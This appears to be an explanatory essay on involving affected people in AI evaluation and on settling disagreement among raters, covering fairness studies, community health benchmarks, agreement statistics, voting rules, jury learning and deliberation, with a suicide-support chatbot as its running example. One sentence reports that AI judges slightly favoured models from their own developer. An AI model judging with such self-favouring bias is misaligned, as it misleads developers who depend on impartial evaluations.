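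Another argument for asking affected people is that the developer owes them a justification. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that AI systems shape access to loans and university places, so citizens should have a right to deliberate on how developers use data, the aims of algorithms and how people can obtain redress. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion. Lagerspetz points out that this condition is hypothetical, so a developer could in principle meet it without asking anybody. In practice, a company that only imagines the discussion is likely to find its own reasons convincing. Asking people gives them a chance to raise objections the company hadn't thought of.

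*Experimental Publics*, a paper on public attempts to make AI systems misbehave, distinguishes instrumental feedback from deliberative feedback. The distinction roughly matches the two arguments for involving affected people, which are that they have useful knowledge and that the developer owes them reasons. Only the second argument requires the developer to keep answering people after it has collected their knowledge.

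The third argument, that involvement builds trust, appeals to companies but is the weakest of the three, because people can trust a bad system. Ajmani and colleagues describe "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people only superficially, and cite a review that found many projects trying to "fix" participants' opinions. A developer could invite bereaved parents to a friendly meeting, win their confidence and change nothing. Trust is a good reason to involve people only if their verdicts can affect the system.

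### Four doubts about affected judges

Affected judges may not be typical of the people they are meant to represent. SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of factual knowledge, has 4,326 questions. Zahra and colleagues found that 117 of them ask when Colombian municipalities were founded, and traced these to a single contributor. A count of countries would overstate how global the test is. Similarly, one outspoken former patient could fill the support chatbot's rubric with the failings of one hospital. The developer can reduce this problem by recruiting people with different experiences, limiting how much each one contributes and publishing who took part. These steps can't make the group fully representative, but engineers aren't a representative sample either.

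People may also ask for too little because they are used to bad treatment. Philosophers call what they ask for "adaptive preferences". Someone whom every service has ignored may be grateful for a stock notice with a telephone number. Before asking for her verdict, the developer could show her a much better reply. It could ask what the notice led her to do as well as whether she liked it. But it should be careful about overruling her. She may expect little because she knows what help is available.

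Prejudice is a more serious difficulty, since some users may want the chatbot to treat a minority badly. Giving people power in proportion to their stake limits the influence of prejudiced strangers, but not of prejudiced patients, who have a real stake. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* replies that having a say does not entitle people to override other people's essential interests. In practice, the developer would have to prevent any panel from overriding some protections, such as equal care for gay and straight users. The people protected should help choose those protections.

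Judging is work, and reading message after message about suicide is unpleasant. If the developer doesn't pay judges, it will mostly hear from people who can afford to work for free. It should pay them properly, keep sessions short and let them stop at any time. The expense and effort don't justify leaving affected people out, since a company would hardly dismiss its engineers to avoid paying them.

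### What experts had not looked for

Several recent studies let affected people evaluate a system or help write the standard. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to assess a model that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The model used 20 facts about each applicant, including age, savings and telephone ownership.

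Each participant spent about 95 minutes on the task and received a $20 voucher, or roughly $12.60 an hour. They first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight standard measures of fairness and helped them turn their ideas into precise criteria, using software that could immediately check the model against them. The participants produced 47 criteria.

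| How participants built the criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied a standard measure of outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| Combined standard measures | 8 | 6 |
| Created a new measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| Set rules for what information the model may use | 18 | 12 |

Experts who test models on this dataset usually look at age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Of the 15 criteria that applied a standard measure, only two concerned legally protected characteristics, one age and one gender. Another required the model to recognise creditworthy unskilled workers as reliably as creditworthy people in other jobs. One participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas experts typically protect only the young. Most participants tried to imagine other people's problems, but five drew on their own disadvantages, including an immigrant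 who remembered a past rejection.

Participants sometimes agreed with experts. Three of them independently arrived at the false negative rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly marks as bad risks. Experts often use this measure, but the researchers hadn't shown it to the participants.

The largest difference concerned the information the model may use. Ten criteria required the developer to leave certain facts out of training, and one participant asked why anyone needed to collect gender at all. Experts have a good answer, which is that nobody can measure a gap in approval rates between men and women without knowing the applicants' gender. Suppose a model uses only savings, and 60 percent of men but only 40 percent of women have enough to qualify. Changing an applicant's gender would never change the model's decision, and a participant who only wanted gender left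 out would pass it, even though it would approve men more often than women.

One participant had asked for both the same decision when only gender changes and the same approval rate for men and women, and so would judge that the savings model fails. Affected people can therefore disagree with one another as much as with experts, and the developer can't adopt "their" standard without choosing among them.

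The participants' standards did not seem too low. Most allowed a deviation of no more than 20 percent from their ideal of fairness. That seems at least roughly as strict as a common legal rule of thumb, under which one group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80 percent of another's, although the two limits do not always apply to the same measure. The participants had just spent about an hour thinking about fairness with researchers' help, and their criteria did not have to work in a real bank. The group was also small, and the researchers recruited it partly through a university's social media channels.

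Affected people can also change which questions an evaluator asks. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) describe Samiksha, a test of health chatbots they developed in India between June and August 2025. They interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health with local communities. Fifteen paid data workers who used chatbots themselves then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

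The researchers drew example questions from the interviews, such as how to change gynaecologists without awkwardness when the current one tells your mother everything. One worker's question began with a friend's claim that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another worker wanted to control diabetes without taking medicine. Many medical benchmarks consist of exam questions, which test whether a model can identify the right treatment but are less likely to test whether it can help someone whose problem partly involves her mother or a rumour.

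The workers knew some settings better than others. All 15 were between 19 and 36, so they saw care for the elderly, one of the topics, mainly from the position of a younger relative.

### When their scores differ

In the next stage of Samiksha, 23 data workers rated answers from three AI models for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and apparent accuracy. Twelve of them had also written questions. Two models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, also rated the answers.

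The AI judges gave almost everything high marks, while the people were harsher and their scores varied more. Human scores correlated with those of either AI judge at only about 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The two AI judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40. The AI judges agreed with people least about helpfulness.

Part of this gap may come from how the AI judges used the scale. When a judge gives nearly every answer the top mark, its scores hardly vary, so they can't track anyone else's closely. But the AI judges and the people also differed when they only had to pick the better of two answers. Everyone put Llama last, but the people preferred Qwen3 to Sarvam-M, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Newer AI judges may come closer to human raters, but a developer would have to check this with people from the community concerned.

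Hamna and colleagues compared the workers with AI judges, so their study doesn't show how far the workers would have differed from doctors. The workers rated whether an answer *seemed* accurate. They could tell whether advice about diabetes was clear and practical, but clear, practical advice can still put a patient in hospital. For a health chatbot, the developer needs clinicians to check whether the advice is medically correct and local people to check whether anyone could follow it.

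People can also disagree about the categories themselves. In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) studied an automated method for labelling what students say during group work in mathematics. Six adults, all current or former educators, labelled five transcripts containing 41,196 utterances. The researchers then chose GPT-5.1 because its labels most closely matched the adults'.

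One of the researchers observed lessons in a US classroom, interviewed four eighth-graders and went through the model's labels with them. One student, Ximena, had been working on 91 divided by 9 when she complained about how angry maths made her. The model labelled the complaint off-task. Ximena disagreed, saying, "I was talking about math but not in a good way".

The usual test would not have detected her objection. Of the remarks that GPT-5.1 called off-task, 73.4 percent were off-task according to the adults. This is its precision. It also found 92.1 percent of the remarks that the adults called off-task, which is its recall. Researchers combine the two in an F1 score:

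F1 = 2 × 0.734 × 0.921 / (0.734 + 0.921) ≈ 0.82

As with the support chatbot whose designers also graded its test, a perfect score would show only that the model's answers matched the adults' judgments. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues argue that some of the students' objections require changing the categories, not just the model's instructions.

Students have a reason to deny that they were off-task, so their word shouldn't settle the matter. But Ximena's account fits the transcript, in which she had just been doing the division. Four students can show that a mistake exists, though not how common such mistakes are. Ximena also knew what she had meant better than any adult who might have spoken for her.

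### Verdicts that are hard to turn into a test

A developer can't bring Ximena back every time it changes its model, so it would like to write down what people notice and have software apply it. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this with images in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They held hour-long online workshops with blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom and with current and former residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed how AI-generated images should and should not show objects they knew, such as a guide cane, a braille notetaker, a snake boat used in Kerala's festival races and a South Indian drum called the mridangam.

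The researchers turned these discussions into rubrics and explored having an AI model apply them to new images. The rubrics reflected participants' experience of using the objects and their preferences about how their culture should appear. Those preferences can't be checked against a correct answer. Johnson and colleagues treated participants as experts on their own experience but did not claim that these participants represented everyone in their community, so another workshop might well produce a different rubric.

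One limitation of automating the rubrics was that a grading model can apply a criterion only if it recognises what the criterion describes. If a rubric said how a blind person should hold a guide cane, a grader trained mostly on images of walking sticks might pass an image that any cane user would reject. Better wording only partly solves this, so here too people who know the subject need to check a sample.

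Sometimes the only obstacle is the tool. The software that Luo and colleagues built could not express rules that banned a fact from training, or criteria based on the model's accuracy. The researchers had to program unsupported criteria by hand while the participant waited. A better tool would solve that, but it would help less with the two participants who rejected a fixed pass mark. One of them thought the limit should depend on the overall distribution of credit scores and on what a bank considered acceptable. An evaluator can't apply that standard until someone specifies how the limit should depend on those two factors.

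Hamna and colleagues wrote no model answers for Samiksha because good ones would have taken a lot of expert time, and many of the questions had no single right answer. For example, there are several reasonable ways to leave a gynaecologist who talks to your mother. Omitting model answers kept the test faithful to the questions but made it expensive to repeat, because each new chatbot needs new ratings, either from people or from AI judges whose ratings of helpfulness have little in common with the community's. The civil-society organisations were unpaid and could spare only a few hour-long sessions, so data workers, who earned 20 rupees per evaluation, would do most of the human rating.

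The researchers could use Ximena's objection fairly easily by adding a category for frustration with the task and testing whether GPT-5.1 applies it as students would. Other remarks are harder to use because GPT-5.1 had only the words, and the adults sometimes needed to know a student's tone of voice, or what she was pointing at, to understand what she meant.

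## What should happen when the people who design the feedback disagree?

A developer that asks engineers, clinicians and former patients to design its feedback will often get conflicting answers. Suppose the support chatbot gave a distressed user a crisis number and then said goodbye, and one feedback designer accepts the reply while another rejects it. They might disagree for any of four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

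| Source of disagreement | Example | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One designer overlooked the goodbye | A second look |
| Ambiguous rubric | The rubric asks for "support", and they disagree about whether a phone number counts | Clearer wording |
| Different facts | One thinks the crisis line answers all night, the other that nobody picks up after midnight | Checking |
| Different values | One cares more about getting the user to a professional quickly, the other about not leaving her alone | Perhaps nothing, so they need a fair way to decide |

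These causes can combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, notes that people from different groups may read the same unclear text in systematically different ways. Many disagreements have little to do with morality. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted examples in which raters preferred different replies, and found disagreements about layout and personal taste as well as about when a chatbot should refuse a request.

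It makes sense for designers to look for errors, unclear wording and factual disputes before they vote. Otherwise, they may adopt a policy that few of them would support once they understood one another.

### How much do the raters disagree?

Suppose two raters mark 100 of the chatbot's replies as acceptable or unacceptable.

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 40 | 20 |
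| First rater rejects | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70 replies. The first rater accepts 60 percent of the replies and the second accepts 50 percent, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50 percent. Cohen's kappa is therefore

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Capable AI models agree with each other about as well when they apply a behaviour specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the replies. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among all three judges and corrects for chance, was 0.42.

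The direction of the splits can suggest why raters disagree, which kappa doesn't show. Of the 30 disputed replies, the first rater alone accepted 20 and the second alone accepted 10, so the first may be more lenient, though two equally strict raters would produce a split at least that uneven about 10 percent of the time. The developer could learn more by showing raters some replies twice without telling them. A rater who contradicts herself has probably made an error or is unsure, but she is more likely to have a reason for a verdict she repeats.

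Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a formula that separates people's own doubts from the differences between them. They ask each rater whether a rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and combine the answers into a number *x*, which is 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited and 0.5 for a rater who can't say either. If x̄ is the average across raters, their disagreement about the case is

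4x̄(1 − x̄) = [average of 4x(1 − x)] + [4 × variance of x].

The average on the right measures the raters' own doubts, and the variance measures how far they differ from one another.

Suppose ten designers consider the rule "contact a relative only if the user is in serious danger". The user has bought pills but promises not to take them tonight. If all ten are unsure what the rule implies, every *x* is 0.5 and the total is 1, all of it from doubt. If five are certain that the rule permits a call and five that it forbids one, the total is again 1, but all of it comes from differences between them. Unsure designers probably need a clearer rule or more information about the user, whereas designers who are certain but split should start by asking one another what they think "serious danger" means.

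### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree about such cases. They used 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other problems. Three certified psychiatrists practised using a rubric together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

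The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the replies. A value of 1 means the raters agreed perfectly, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The values for the eight qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

These figures may make the disagreement seem larger than it was. A typical score was about half a point from the average of the three psychiatrists. The intraclass correlation also falls when the replies are similar in quality, because there is little real variation to detect. But the psychiatrists disagreed more about replies concerning suicide, where a bad reply could do the most damage, than about those concerning ADHD.

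Jafari and colleagues call the disagreement principled because it followed a pattern that the psychiatrists could explain. The most lenient psychiatrist gave a higher score than the strictest in 52 percent of comparisons and a lower one in 15 percent. They differed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explained the limits of an AI system. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. The most lenient gave 170 replies a 4, and the strictest gave 163 of those a 2.

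In interviews, the strictest psychiatrist said that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The most lenient also asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, while the strictest emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and the third cared most about whether the reply would lead the user to seek help. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would have settled these differences, because somebody would have had to give up a defensible view of good care.

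The interviews support this explanation, but the rubric probably caused some of the gap. Under it, a reply scored 2 if it had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it clearly stated its role and recommended professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. If the rubric had asked about the disclaimer, the diagnosis and the referral separately, the psychiatrists might have agreed on what each reply contained. Any remaining disagreement would have been about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

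The harm scores raise another doubt. The strictest psychiatrist gave the highest scores for harm, averaging more than 4.7 out of 5. Jafari and colleagues infer that this psychiatrist saw more danger in the replies, which would fit the low scores elsewhere. But in the rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrist followed the rubric, the high scores mean they saw little danger, which seems harder to reconcile with the low scores elsewhere.

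The study is good evidence that experts can disagree for considered reasons. It is weaker evidence of how much of their disagreement had such reasons, because each psychiatrist scored each reply only once and might have scored it differently a second time.

### What an average hides

Developers often average the scores when evaluators disagree. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 for boundaries and another gives it 2, the average is 3. In this rubric, a 3 describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. A chatbot trained on the average would therefore learn from a judgement that neither psychiatrist made. Averaging can be a reasonable compromise on matters of degree, such as how long a reply should be, but it doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chatbot should remind a user that it is an AI.

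Averages also hide how a group is divided. A panel that scores a reply 3, 3 and 3 has the same average as one that scores it 1, 3 and 5, but somebody on the divided panel may think the reply is dangerous.

Comparing pairs of replies loses similar information. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, an even split could mean that nobody cares much which reply wins, or that half the raters strongly prefer one reply and half strongly prefer the other. If each rater makes only one comparison, the developer can't tell which is true. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to find out.

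### Nine designers and four voting rules

The designers could vote instead of averaging scores. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, shows that the result can depend on the voting rule.

Suppose nine designers rank three replies to the woman who no longer sees the point of carrying on. Reply A gives her a crisis number and ends the conversation. Reply B gives her the number, asks whether she is safe and keeps talking. Reply C keeps talking and gives the number only if she asks for it. Their rankings are:

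- Four designers: A > B > C
- Three designers: C > B > A
- Two designers: B > C > A

| Rule | How it works | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Everyone votes for one favourite | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Run-off | The top two in the plurality vote face each other | C 5, A 4 | C |
| Borda count | 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
| Pairwise majority | The designers vote on each pair | B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 | B |

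Plurality voting selects A even though five of the nine designers like it least. The run-off eliminates B in the first round because only two designers put it first, yet B is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other options in pairwise votes.

B seems the best choice here, since no designer ranks it last. The Borda count rewards broad acceptability, but Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A stock notice could do well because nobody strongly dislikes it.

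Developers who train a reward model on comparisons already use a voting rule, whether or not they chose it. With unlimited data and a separate score for every reply, the standard Bradley–Terry model ranks replies exactly as the Borda count does. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also relies on this result. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted rate of winning against the others matches its actual rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a reply that wins more often must get a higher score. In the example, B wins (5 + 6) / 18 ≈ 61 percent of the votes in its two contests, while A and C each win 44 percent.

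Some developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks replies by how many pairwise contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. C now ranks above A because it beats A by one vote, whereas they tied under the Borda count. Replacing the split votes therefore changes the voting rule, even though it looks like data cleaning. *Differential Voting* (2026) provides training methods that correspond to different voting rules, so developers can choose one deliberately.

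Reward models match voting rules less closely in practice. A reward model also has to score replies that nobody has compared, so it scores all replies with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, a simple reward model can score one reply below another even when every rater preferred the first.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A developer might hope to find a voting rule without such faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

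- It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting on pairs of replies can fail to produce a consistent ranking, even when each designer's own ranking is consistent. If three designers rank the replies A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

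The Borda count avoids circles, but extra options can change its result. Suppose the language model that writes the candidate replies adds two near-copies of C, and all nine designers rank the copies just below C. With five replies, a first place earns 4 points, a second place earns 3, and so on down to 0 for last place. C now gets 4 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 26 points and B gets 4 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 23, so C wins even though nobody has changed their mind about B and C.

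Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a practical problem because language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that closely resemble others. The developer then has to decide how to measure resemblance.

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule of this type works for every possible set of rankings. It doesn't show that group decisions are arbitrary or that all voting rules are equally bad. The nine designers are an easier case because their three replies lie on a scale from handing the user over to keeping her talking, and each designer likes a reply less the further it is from their own favourite. When an odd number of people have preferences like these, pairwise majority voting never produces a cycle.

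When a circle occurs, the developer could choose at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no single reply or other mixture of replies would be expected to beat it in a majority vote. In the three-way circle, each reply gets a one-third chance. This treats the designers equally, but two users who send the same message could get different help, and nobody could give them a good reason for the difference.

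Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, also have a simulated robot choose at random when its moral reasons conflict and it has no ranking of them. For example, the robot may have to choose between waiting for someone to cross a narrow bridge and pushing past to save a drowning person. A human judge can correct the robot by telling it what it should have done and why. But the method assumes a single judge, so somebody would first have to settle any disagreement among several judges.

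Voting theory may also not apply neatly to AI. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument for using it, which is that people will always disagree, so developers need a principled way to combine their views. It also reports a warning against applying the theorems naively, since AI systems and the situations they face keep changing. Even where the theorems apply, voting is a poor way to settle factual questions, such as whether a crisis line is open.

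### Errors and unclear rubrics

Voting works well against independent errors, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the raters share. If a question has a right answer and each of three raters independently finds it 80 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

Combining several AI judges can help for the same reason. *SpecEval* (2025) found that some judges were consistently stricter than others when applying the same behaviour specification, and that two judges slightly favoured models from their own developer. The paper recommends combining several judges, which should reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks but won't correct a misreading they share.

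If raters understand a rubric differently, the developer should rewrite it. To find unclear passages in specifications, Zhang and colleagues had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, and compared the answers of twelve models. Three AI judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec. Where the five models disagreed most, the judges found fault with all five answers 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent where the models disagreed least. Strong disagreement among the models was therefore a useful sign that the specification might be faulty.

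In one case, a chatbot wrote a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change at a parent's request. The judge o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy, but it would first have to decide how far to defer to parents. Rewriting a rule often turns an argument about words into one about values, which is still progress because people then know what they are arguing about.

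Sometimes a specification contains a conflict that no definition can remove. In its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to assume that users had good intentions and to avoid helping with harm, and some requests made it hard to do both. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, but any long list of principles is likely to contain similar conflicts. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that failing to specify which principle takes priority leaves the choice to raters and training algorithms.

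Designers who disagree may not reach agreement by leaving a rule vague. Dong and colleagues expected vague statements to attract broader support, but found no such effect in data from two large public discussions. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement rather than win over opponents. The result is tentative, because the researchers measured ambiguity with simulated raters, a method they had checked against real people on only one topic. A vague rule also passes the dispute on to the raters, who may have less time and information than the designers.

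### Different facts and a second rating

When designers disagree because they have different beliefs about the users, a clearer rubric won't help. One of the three psychiatrists said that raters have to imagine who will receive a reply, and may imagine different people. Some of their apparent disagreement about clinical philosophy may therefore have come from different assumptions about the user. A developer can reduce these differences by adding details to the test case, for example that the user lives alone and has called a crisis line before.

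Other factual disputes need evidence. The same psychiatrist thought that a cold, generic reply could make someone close the chat and never try again. The developer could check in its records whether users leave more often after the chatbot reminds them that it is an AI. The records wouldn't show what happened to those who left, but they would be better evidence than the designers' intuitions.

The designers can also explain their verdicts to one another and then rate the replies again. This is most useful when confident people disagree. Dong and colleagues describe Judgment Sieve, a method Chen and Zhang developed in 2023. It gives raters more context when they are individually unsure and has them deliberate when they disagree. Matching the step to the problem reduced both doubt and disagreement, while treating every item the same way tended to reduce one while making the other worse.

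A second rating can also hide disagreement, since people may change their scores to fit in. Jafari and colleagues worry that after long discussions, ratings would measure conformity instead of professional judgement. How the group runs the discussion matters a lot, but the developer can at least have people rate privately, keep both sets of ratings and ask anyone who changes a score to say why. Learning that the line closes at midnight is a good reason to change a score, unlike seeing that everyone else gave it a 4.

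### Choosing a jury or keeping the disagreement

If the designers still disagree after they have corrected mistakes, clarified the rubric and checked the facts, they probably have different values, and somebody has to decide whose values count. An ethicist may help them see where they differ, but there is little evidence that an ethicist's deciding vote would be better than anyone else's.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make this choice explicit. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new example. The developer decides how many jury seats go to raters with particular characteristics. The software then repeatedly draws juries of that composition, predicts each juror's score, averages the scores within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

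Suppose the system predicts that former patients would score a stock notice 2 out of 5 and that clinicians would score it 4. A jury of three former patients and nine clinicians would give it an average of (3 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 12 = 3.5. With nine former patients and three clinicians, the average would be 2.5. If the pass mark is 3, whether the notice passes depends on how the seats are allocated.

An ordinary average also gives each group a weight, but that weight depends on who happened to sign up as a rater. Jury learning lets other people see the weights and object to them. It doesn't determine what the weights should be, although the size of each group's stake is a reasonable guide. Because the jurors are only predictions, they can't consider an argument or point out something the rubric missed, and the predictions may be poor for groups with few raters in the data.

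A developer can also keep the whole range of verdicts in its training data. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before rating, so that developers can match each score to an approach. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts who share its approach. This is harder for developers of general-purpose chatbots, who don't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

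Even when the data preserve disagreement, the chatbot still has to send one reply. Keeping the range of views works best when people can safely receive different replies, for example when they choose between a warm and a brisk tone. In more dangerous cases, disagreement is most useful as a warning. Jafari and colleagues suggest that developers respond by having a person review the case or by making the system more cautious.

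### Letting arguments compete

Votes and juries count verdicts without examining the reasons for them. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose a system that compares stakeholders' arguments. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house could do nothing, tell only the parents or also tell the police. The software builds arguments from rules that the stakeholders have supplied:

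- **Law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should alert the police.
- **Parents:** the house should tell the parents, and then there is no need for the police.
- **Manufacturer:** a company that wants to do good to its customers shouldn't report them unless the law requires it.
- **Child:** smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal behaviour.

The house has detected that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the child's argument. The two internally consistent positions that remain are the legal argument for calling the police and the parents' and manufacturer's combined arguments against it.

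The software chooses between them using a ranking of values, which in the example puts legality first, followed by responsibility and privacy. Liao and colleagues consider two methods for comparing sets of values. The house calls the police under the first method, while the positions tie under the second. If privacy had been ranked highest, the house would not have called the police under the first method.

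Argumentation settles the factual question in this example, but the moral question depends on the ranking, which Liao and colleagues assume somebody has already supplied. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a later version of Jiminy first checks whether the arguments resolve the dilemma, then tries combining the stakeholders' rules. It applies rules about whose view takes precedence in that context only if both attempts fail. The method also produces an explanation that people can challenge. A teenager who does smoke for medical reasons could point out which step was wrong, which is much harder to do with a score from a reward model.

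### Should a machine act where people disagree?

The Andersons, who built MedEthEx, take a stricter view in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), arguing that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They later extended this to whole domains in their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, saying that a machine should not function autonomously in one if there is no consensus about how it should behave there. The World Economic Forum's *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016) adds that ignoring this limit could provoke a backlash against all autonomous machines.

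Their software, GenEth, can help people find out whether a disagreement is genuine by showing whether they noticed different morally relevant features, judged the same features to be present to different degrees, or weighted them differently. For example, an ethicist might say that a car should take control from a driver who is far above the speed limit, but not from one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. Her verdicts look inconsistent until she adds the danger to the passenger as a feature. Two ethicists may likewise agree once one of them learns about the passenger. If they agree on which features are present and to what degree but still reach different verdicts, they are weighing the features differently, and more information is unlikely to help.

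The Andersons' rule works well when a competent person is available and waiting does little harm. It is harder to apply to the support chatbot at three in the morning. If the chatbot declines to decide, it will probably give the woman a crisis number and end the conversation, which is reply A, the one five of the nine designers liked least. The designers still have to choose what the chatbot does until a person can take over.

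They also have to decide how much agreement counts as a consensus. Suppose each ethicist on a panel has an independent 5 percent chance of dissenting from any verdict. A panel of five will be unanimous in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent of cases, and a panel of 30 in only 21 percent. A developer could therefore give the machine more freedom just by appointing a smaller panel. Requiring 90 percent agreement instead of unanimity would stop one person from blocking every decision, but it would turn the rule into another kind of vote.

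If a developer applied the rule to a whole domain, it might have to withdraw the support chatbot, since even three psychiatrists with similar training could not agree on what makes a good reply. Some people would welcome that, but people in distress also write to general-purpose chatbots, whose developers can't avoid choosing some reply. Applying the rule case by case is more practical. The chatbot can send replies that nearly all the designers accept and pass disputed cases to a counsellor when one is on duty. When no counsellor is on duty, the designers could choose reply B, record the objections of those who preferred A or C, and set a date to review what happened to the users who received it.

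## What separates deliberating with users from consulting them?

Suppose the designers of the support chatbot are reviewing how their rules have worked, and a user tells them that the chatbot called her sister without asking and that the call made things worse. If the designers are only consulting her, they record her complaint about the rule on alerting relatives and discuss it after she has left. If they are deliberating with her, they explain that they adopted the rule because some users who have taken pills can't call anyone themselves. She might reply that the chatbot could ask every new user, on a calm day, whom to contact in an emergency. The designers would then have to adopt her suggestion or tell her what is wrong with it.

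In consultation, designers collect people's views but keep the reasoning and the decision to themselves. In deliberation, all parties exchange reasons, must answer one another, and may change their minds. The difference has little to do with time, since a user and an engineer can deliberate in four emails while a company can spend a whole weekend only consulting people.

### Four tests

Companies use both words loosely, so it is safer to look at what the designers actually do:

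1. **Do the designers give their reasons and hear replies?** Publishing an explanation is only half of this. The user could improve the rule because she learned its purpose and then had a chance to respond.
2. **Can users change the questions?** A questionnaire that asks whether the chatbot should alert a relative, yes or no, has no place for a contact chosen in advance. A comment box helps only if somebody reads the comments and can add an option.
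3. **Must the designers answer objections?** They needn't agree with every objection, but they can't skip the awkward ones.
4. **Who decides?** The designers might keep the decision, share it with users or hand it over.

The first three tests are mainly about the exchange of reasons, and the last is about power. The second is also partly about power, since whoever sets the questions can exclude an unwelcome option.

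The difference also depends on who exchanges reasons with whom. If twelve former patients discuss the chatbot for two days and send the developer a report, and the developer never replies, the patients have deliberated with one another, but the developer has only consulted them.

### Reasons and power

Designers can exchange reasons with users without giving them any power, and can give them power without exchanging reasons. That makes four combinations:

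| | The designers keep the decision | Users hold or share the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Little exchange of reasons** | A survey | A binding vote without discussion |
| **Designers and users answer each other** | An advisory citizens' jury | A co-governed project |

The developer might survey 1,000 users about the rule on alerting relatives and do what it likes with the results. A citizens' jury is a small group, usually chosen by lot, that hears evidence, discusses it and reports its conclusions. If the jury is only advisory, it could question the designers for two days and get a written answer to each recommendation, but the designers could still reject every recommendation.

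In the third case, the developer promises to follow the majority's choice, and users vote on their phones without hearing from anyone. This is neither consultation nor deliberation as defined here. The users have power, but the woman whose sister made things worse has no chance to tell the others what happened before they vote. Users may also have less power than the promise suggests. If the vote binds the developer only when 30 percent of users take part, and 1 percent usually do, the developer still decides.

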